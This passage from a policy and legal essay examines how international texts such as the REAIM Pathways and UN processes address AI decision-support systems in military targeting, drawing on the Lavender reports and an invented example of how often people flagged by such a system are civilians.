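Only 35 of the 85 states at the summit endorsed the Pathways on 5 February, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). RSIS counted 40 by 26 February, and the official list, *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, had 45 by early July. The list includes Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Ukraine, as well as Pakistan and Turkey, which are not parties to Additional Protocol I. It does not include the United States,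 China, Israel, Russia or India. The Pathways is the first REAIM text that neither the United States nor China has endorsed.

Delegates told Reuters that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some governments hesitant to sign joint agreements. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while their adversaries do not. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) who advised on the process, said some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Harjani and Liu add that the summit had been postponed from late 2025 and had lost momentum.

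Neither the American nor the Chinese government gave any of these explanations. The closest the United States came was its warning against "a global governance regime", which accompanied a vote at the UN in October 2025. Afina's point may explain some of the hesitation elsewhere, but it is not enough to explain American hesitation, because the United States wrote the Declaration's measures on testing and auditing. The change of administration is a likelier cause.

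### The campaign against Iran

On 28 February 2026, a little over three weeks after the summit, the United States began Operation Epic Fury, an air and missile campaign against Iran. Only part of the campaign's use of decision support is on the public record. Human Rights Watch collected the available claims, and the evidence for them varies in strength.

In a public update on 11 March, US Central Command confirmed using AI to identify potential targets and speed up decisions. Senior officials attributed much of the campaign's pace and scale to AI-enabled targeting. Defense Department figures showed a surge in use of the Maven Smart System, a software platform from Palantir.

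Press reports go further, stating that US forces relied on Maven, linked to Anthropic's language model Claude, to identify priority targets and help select munitions. If so, the software was used in at least two parts of target development: the choice of target and the choice of weapon.

Some critics allege that over-reliance on AI caused targeting errors and civilian casualties. Human Rights Watch reports the allegation without endorsing it. To test it, investigators would need to know what the system recommended in a particular attack, what other intelligence the staff had, and how long anyone spent on the decision. A high tempo is possible with careful checking by a large staff or with hardly any checking. An audit trail of the kind in paragraph 18 could show which occurred, at least to investigators inside the Pentagon.

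States that endorsed the Pathways want speed as well. In 2025 British forces tried out Project ASGARD, a prototype targeting system, during a NATO exercise in Estonia. Its promoters said it could cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes. Britain has endorsed a text that makes human involvement depend partly on operational context, while building a system that would leave its operators less time.

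### Decision support at the United Nations

The Netherlands and South Korea, which founded REAIM, also sponsored two General Assembly resolutions on AI in the military domain. The Assembly adopted Resolution 79/239 in December 2024, which led to a report by the Secretary-General containing states' views. Blanchard and Bruun cite the resolution, alongside the Blueprint, for the principle that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. The Assembly adopted Resolution 80/58 in December 2025 and called for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva. RSIS disagrees with observers who thought this UN track had drawn states away from the summits, since the same two governments were behind both and wanted to take REAIM's ideas to more states.

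The exchanges ran from 15 to 17 June 2026 and included civil society as well as governments, according to Privacy International's *Time to address the human rights implications of AI in the military domain* (2026). In its briefing for the meeting, Human Rights Watch demanded an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions. The moratorium would end only once states had ensured, among other things, that the speed and scale of operations stay within users' cognitive capacities. Governments buying these systems for their speed are unlikely to agree. Human Rights Watch's request for common good practices on testing, legal review and auditing is more likely to succeed, and those practices would supply some of the detail missing from the Pathways.

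In *AI in the Military Domain*, Vestner and Cleobury (2026) count the UN discussions as a new forum for norms on military AI. Over the summer, UNIDIR set up a centre on AI, peace and security with money from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). The centre planned to launch another forum, on military uses of AI, on 22 October. UNIDIR's head, Robin Geiss, warned that "the margin for human judgment is increasingly narrow" but was vague about what the forum would do. The centre's funding is notable because the United States and China had both stayed out of the Pathways.

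Two General Assembly votes dealt with related subjects rather than AI decision support in military targeting. A resolution on autonomous weapons won the support of 163 states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. On 25 November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee approved a draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) describes the draft as covering non-military uses.

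The main UN decision of the autumn came from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Its review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and on 20 November EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026) reported that the negotiating mandate was still unresolved. The next day, governments agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draft the text, but governments did not settle whether it will be legally binding. The United States had favoured a nonbinding instrument, while Austria, Brazil, Mexico and others had proposed negotiating a binding one.

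The decision does not cover decision support, because the UN describes the weapons concerned as ones that attack without human intervention. An operator who approves everything the system recommends is a harder case, since the drafters could decide that such approval does not count as intervention. If they don't, strict rules on autonomous weapons might encourage armies to keep a token human in the process and call the result decision support. The rules could still help indirectly. Blanchard and Bruun note that measures from the weapons talks, such as audit trails and responsible chains of command, suit both autonomous weapons and decision support.

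### Three options for a forum

In June 2025, Blanchard and Bruun wrote that no multilateral forum was dedicated to decision support, and they described three ways to proceed. One was to add it to the existing talks on autonomous weapons. Diplomats there have spent a decade discussing how people work with automated targeting, so they would not have to start again. But they mostly avoid singling out AI, and their mandate covers only weapons. States would have to either limit the discussion to the few decision-support systems that most resemble weapons or include so many applications that it became shallow.

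A second option is a dedicated process, such as a new track within REAIM or the General Assembly, or an expert group attached to the weapons talks. It could properly examine data collection, human rights and over-reliance on software, but it would take time and money, and governments would first have to agree on which systems to discuss. Since the two kinds of system overlap in practice, separate processes might produce contradictory rules.

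States could instead not treat decision support separately and hope that general principles on military AI will cover it. This keeps the discussion flexible, but Blanchard and Bruun expect it to produce high-level results without detailed safeguards. They do not choose between the options, but they recommend that states consider whether decision support needs a dedicated process.

Since then, states have mostly stayed with general principles, with paragraph 12 as a small exception. The first option has probably become less attractive because the experts on autonomous weapons now have their own rules to write. The second option would be easiest to set up as a working group inside REAIM. The United States and China would be absent for now, but the group's members could at least agree on what an audit trail should record.

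The next REAIM summit is due to be held in Nairobi in April 2027. In February, RSIS had thought it unclear whether a fourth summit would take place, but in June Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, announced that his country would host it (Etyang, 2026, *Kenya to host global military AI summit in 2027*). The Ministry of Defence's *Kenya to Host Global Military AI Summit in 2027* (2026) confirmed the plan, and its *Ministry of Defence Steps Up Preparation for REAIM 2027 Summit* (2026) reports that preparations are under way. Thigo said the summit would move from policy discussions to practical implementation. For paragraph 12, that would mean deciding how much weight each factor carries, since an army cannot train its operators on an unranked list.

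## Do the texts leave open how certain an attacker must be?

Even if the Nairobi summit ranks those factors, an operator will still not know how certain to be before approving a name. Critics correctly say that the operative provisions of the four texts set no level of certainty, do not mention doubt about whether someone is a civilian, and do not specify what a user must check before acting on a score. The Blueprint does, however, come close to specifying a check.

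The REAIM Pathways to Action, the newest of the texts, mentions civilians once, in an opening paragraph on the benefits of military AI. In paragraph 15, "verification" means verifying the software, not the target. The Call to Action does not mention targets at all. Measure B of the Political Declaration encourages states to use AI to protect civilians, but does not address what to do when it is unclear whether someone is a civilian. Under the Blueprint, personnel should be able to understand, explain and trace a system's outputs. Operators with this ability can check the score a system gives a person, but this principle does not require them to trace every score, or to reject anyone whose score they can't trace.

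### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, an army uses a system to score 1,000,000 adults, of whom 30,000 are fighters. At the chosen threshold, the system flags 90 per cent of the fighters and only 1 per cent of the civilians. That is 27,000 fighters and 9,700 civilians, so about 26 per cent of the people flagged are civilians.

The 1 per cent is the false-positive rate, the share of all civilians whom the system flags. An operator with a name in front of her needs the other figure, the share of flagged people who are civilians. If *p* is the proportion of fighters in the population, *t* the proportion of fighters flagged and *f* the proportion of civilians flagged, then:

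civilian share of the list = *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *tp*]

The result depends heavily on *p*, as the table shows for the same software and the same threshold.

| Fighters among 1,000,000 adults | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Civilian share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 52% |
| 30,000 | 27,000 | 9,700 | 26% |
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 9,000 | 9% |

An army can only estimate how many fighters it faces, especially when they live among civilians. Even a good estimate would give only the average chance that someone on the list is a fighter. One man may have scored far above the threshold, while another may have crossed it because he uses his brother's old phone.

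Lowering the threshold makes the average still more misleading. Suppose the system now flags 95 per cent of the 30,000 fighters and 3 per cent of the civilians. This adds 1,500 fighters and 19,400 civilians to the list. Civilians make up about half of the whole list but 93 per cent of the new names, so an operator who knew only the system's overall accuracy would badly misjudge the additions.

Suppose an operator receives one name from the original list. Under the Call to Action, he would remain responsible for his decision and should have been trained on the system's limitations. The Declaration adds that he should take appropriate care and be trained against automation bias. Under the Blueprint, he should be able to trace the records behind the score. He might find a mistake about a phone that way, but not that one person in four on the list is a civilian. Under the Pathways, he should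 use his own judgement, after "a structured training and familiarisation phase". He could do everything in all four texts without learning the 26 per cent figure, and if he did learn it, he would find nothing in them about whether to approve the name.

### The dispute over Lavender

The most detailed public account of such a list is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that about two weeks into the Gaza war, staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom the Lavender system had selected, and found that it had correctly identified an affiliation with Hamas in 90 per cent of cases. The army then let officers adopt the system's lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the system had selected someone. One officer said that, at its peak, the system generated 37,000 potential targets.

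The remaining 10 per cent is a share of the people flagged, so it corresponds to the 26 per cent in the invented example, not the 1 per cent. The Lieber Institute infers that Lavender may have misidentified thousands of civilians. That follows if the sample was typical of all 37,000, but the true share may have been higher. A senior officer, B., said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold". He also said that broader definitions of a Hamas operative brought in police and civil defence workers. Another source said the training data had included civil defence workers. Affiliation with Hamas is also a looser category than membership of its military wing.

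B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, checking only that the person was male, on the assumption that the armed groups had no women in their military wings. In the invented example, if half the wrongly flagged civilians were women, this check would reduce the civilian share of the list from 26 to 15 per cent. If the system had already learned to give women low scores, the check would remove hardly anyone. In either case, the check could not protect a civilian man. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man.

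Another user said the protocol was to go ahead without knowing whether the machine was right, because "you know that statistically it's fine". B. defended this, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He has a point about grief and anger, but a calm analyst with time to look at the evidence would be a fairer comparison.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject the account. In a reply to the *Guardian*, they denied using an AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist" and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. In a longer statement, last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) adds that a person's inclusion in the database "cannot be solely relied upon" to make him a target. According to the IDF, a human analyst must identify the target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve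 it, and an operational commander then decides whether to strike, with a separate assessment of expected civilian harm for each attack.

Most of this reply is about what the rules require, while the officers described what people did under pressure, so both accounts could be partly true. Its denial of any prediction is the hardest part to accept. Human Rights Watch (2024) cites a February 2023 presentation in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that rated people by their suspected association with militants. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was Lavender or used the same technology. According to +972 Magazine, the same officer also emphasised that people make the final decisions.

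The evidence about the checks is less clear. Kahn and colleagues think the reports of seconds-long reviews were probably wrong. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts partly compatible and asks what vetting followed the machine's initial analysis. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the military's systems.

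### Should armies use probabilities better, or not at all?

Some critics want standards for using probabilities, and Wolf supplies much of the analysis such standards would need. He describes two ways a human can catch the software's mistakes. The operator can check whether the result seems right against some of the same data, although Wolf doubts that anyone could retrace the whole calculation within wartime deadlines. Or she can check a feature the software has not used, as in the reported check on the target's sex. An army could measure how many wrong names each method catches. It would also need to examine how it locates a man after nominating him as a target, because his phone's location is only a proxy for his own.

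Wolf accepts that requiring greater certainty has a military disadvantage. In one of his illustrations, people who show every suspicious feature are fighters 99 per cent of the time, but only half of all fighters show every feature, so a rule requiring every feature would miss the other half. The case for a further precaution also depends on the existing error rate, because halving the errors is worth far more when two in ten nominations are wrong than when one in a hundred is. He sees no inherent reason why AI must make more mistakes than people.

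Standards along these lines could require armies to record why they chose a threshold, disclose error rates to operators and obtain a second kind of evidence before an attack. They would need careful drafting. Wolf himself uses "rate of false positives" in one place for the share of non-targets wrongly flagged (1 per cent in the invented example) and in another for the share of flagged people who are not targets (26 per cent). A government that had promised to disclose "the error rate" could choose the lower figure.

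Human Rights Watch makes the more basic objection, in its June 2026 briefing, that the law requires qualitative judgments, which depend on context, and that statistical inference cannot replace them. An operator who can't see how unreliable an inference is applies the law to a picture of the situation that he can't test. The group fears that protection for civilians will gradually weaken as armies come to treat probabilities as legal assessments. In 2024 it argued that systems like Lavender create presumptions that people are military objectives, although the law presumes they are civilians. A rule that treats a high score as conclusive would reverse the legal presumption, though a score alone does not.

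Because of this objection, Human Rights Watch demands in the same briefing a moratorium on AI-based targeting, including the use of generative AI. Before lifting it, states would have to exclude data gathered in breach of human rights, require predictable and explainable systems, and ensure that life-and-death decisions are not automatic in practice. The moratorium would apply only where AI is "the basis" for a decision. That wording could create a loophole, since the IDF already says its tools are never the sole basis for choosing a target.

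Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, makes a similar argument about weighing civilian harm. She warns that armies are translating legal and ethical judgments into numeric thresholds, such as a cutoff for expected civilian casualties. The practice is older than AI, but she expects the speed and scale of AI systems to entrench it and to weaken commanders' reasoning. +972 Magazine's sources described a limit of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior suspect, applied without weighing individual cases. The IDF denies this. If the sources were right, the IDF had replaced the judgment that the law requires with a fixed number, which could be set without machine learning.

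This objection is strongest for proportionality, because no amount of data can determine what is "excessive". It is weaker for whether a man belongs to an armed group. That is a question of fact, and human analysts also answer it from incomplete evidence, even if they never write down a probability. But someone must first define membership. One of +972 Magazine's sources asked whether an unpaid helper or a former member counts as a Hamas operative. Lawyers disagree about the definition. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, would allow attacks on any member of an organised armed group, whereas the ICRC would allow them only on members with a continuous combat function. Whoever selects the training examples takes a side, perhaps without realising it.

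### The law on doubt already applies

A defender of the texts can reply that they didn't need to mention doubt because they incorporate the law that contains the rule on it. Paragraph 8 of the Pathways calls for compliance with IHL throughout a system's life, and the three earlier texts refer to IHL by name or to international law generally. For parties to Additional Protocol I, these commitments include both the rule on doubt and the duty to verify. Restating only some of the rules might also have implied that the others mattered less.

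This reply shows that the texts do not permit attacks on people whose status is in doubt. It also partly answers Human Rights Watch's complaint that vague talk of "responsibility" risks erasing existing obligations, since a non-binding text cannot erase a treaty.

But the law does not settle how much doubt is too much. Schmitt and Schauss show that the Protocol's drafters considered more specific wording. Australia proposed presuming a person to be a civilian until his status was "otherwise established". Belgium and the United Kingdom proposed keeping the presumption until there were reasonable grounds to think he was about to commit a hostile act. The delegates rejected both amendments and left the required certainty open. Later groups of experts made little progress. A manual on air and missile warfare refers to the doubt that would make a reasonable attacker hold back, while the Tallinn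 Manual on cyber operations calls the level "unsettled". An operator who follows the texts' references to IHL therefore still has to decide whether a score of 90 leaves too much doubt.

### Testing supplies the information

Another defence is that a commander needs good information about a particular system more than a number chosen by diplomats, and that testing, training and audits provide that information. Without tests, nobody in the invented example would have known that the system flagged 90 per cent of fighters and 1 per cent of civilians. Under paragraph 13 of the Pathways, relevant personnel should also take part in development and testing, so some of them could see the system fail before anyone relied on it. The defence is right that nobody could set a sensible threshold without this work.

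Even so, tests can't show how many fighters live in a territory, and the civilian share of the list depends on that number. The false-positive rate may also be hard to measure. Human Rights Watch thinks Lavender relied on a method that learns from data on suspected members and many unlabelled people. Testers could not directly measure how often such a system flags civilians unless they had a reliable sample of known civilians. Results from one conflict also may not apply to the next.

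The texts do not require testers to pass their results to operators. The sharing between countries described in paragraph 23 of the Pathways covers methods for legal reviews and risk assessments, but not error rates.

The officers' account of Lavender is a more serious problem for this defence. They say the army tested the system, then used the 90 per cent result to justify dropping most of the checks. If that is true, having good information without a rule on how to use it made operators less careful.

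### Lawful certainty depends on circumstances

Schmitt and Schauss, who wrote before any of the four texts existed, provide the best legal argument against a fixed number. In their view, the more valuable a target is, the more uncertainty an attacker may accept. They express the balance as an inequality:

value of the desired effect × probability of achieving it > value of the unintended harm × probability of causing it

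The probability on the left combines the chance that the identification is right, the chance that the strike kills the person, and how closely his death is linked to the intended military effect. The probability on the right combines the chance that the identification is wrong with the chance that the strike kills the person.

An average man on the invented list has a 74 per cent chance of being a fighter and a 26 per cent chance of being a civilian. The strike is equally likely to kill him either way, so that factor cancels out. If killing a fighter were certain to produce the desired effect, the value of that effect would have to exceed about 36 per cent of the value placed on the civilian's life. If killing a fighter had only a one-in-ten chance of producing the effect, that threshold would be ten times as high. Schmitt and Schauss warn against using the formula mechanically, since nobody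 can measure such values. It still shows why the 26 per cent figure alone cannot determine whether an attack is lawful. The likely deaths of the man's family require a separate proportionality assessment.

They also cite ICRC guidance that says how much doubt is acceptable depends on the available intelligence, the urgency and the harm a mistake would cause. Requiring 95 per cent certainty in every case could be too strict for a soldier facing an apparent suicide bomber and too lax for an attack on a suspected clerk asleep at home.

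Yet a standard that varies can still give guidance. Geoffrey Corn, one of the scholars they discuss, adapts the graduated tests of American search-and-seizure law to require stronger evidence for some kinds of target than for others. Adil Haque requires at least that the evidence that someone is a lawful target clearly outweigh the evidence that he is protected, and that it be reliable enough to support a belief. Haque might require near-certainty for a member who does only minor administrative work.

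Schmitt and Schauss prefer their own balance to either proposal, but they agree with Haque that a less valuable target calls for more certainty. Lavender's junior suspects reportedly received the opposite treatment. One officer said verification was worth an analyst's time only when the suspect was a senior commander. States could reject that practice in a declaration without agreeing on a required percentage of certainty.

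Armies have also adopted standards expressed in words rather than percentages as policy. American forces in Afghanistan and Iraq needed "positive identification", defined as reasonable certainty that a target was legitimate. In 2013 the White House required "near certainty" for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields. Schmitt and Schauss dislike the term "positive identification" because soldiers may mistake it for a fixed legal threshold. A non-binding declaration could avoid that confusion by stating that its standard is policy, not law. Their argument against a single percentage for every attack is convincing, but an army should still choose a standard for each use of a scoring system and tell operators how many of the names are likely to be wrong.
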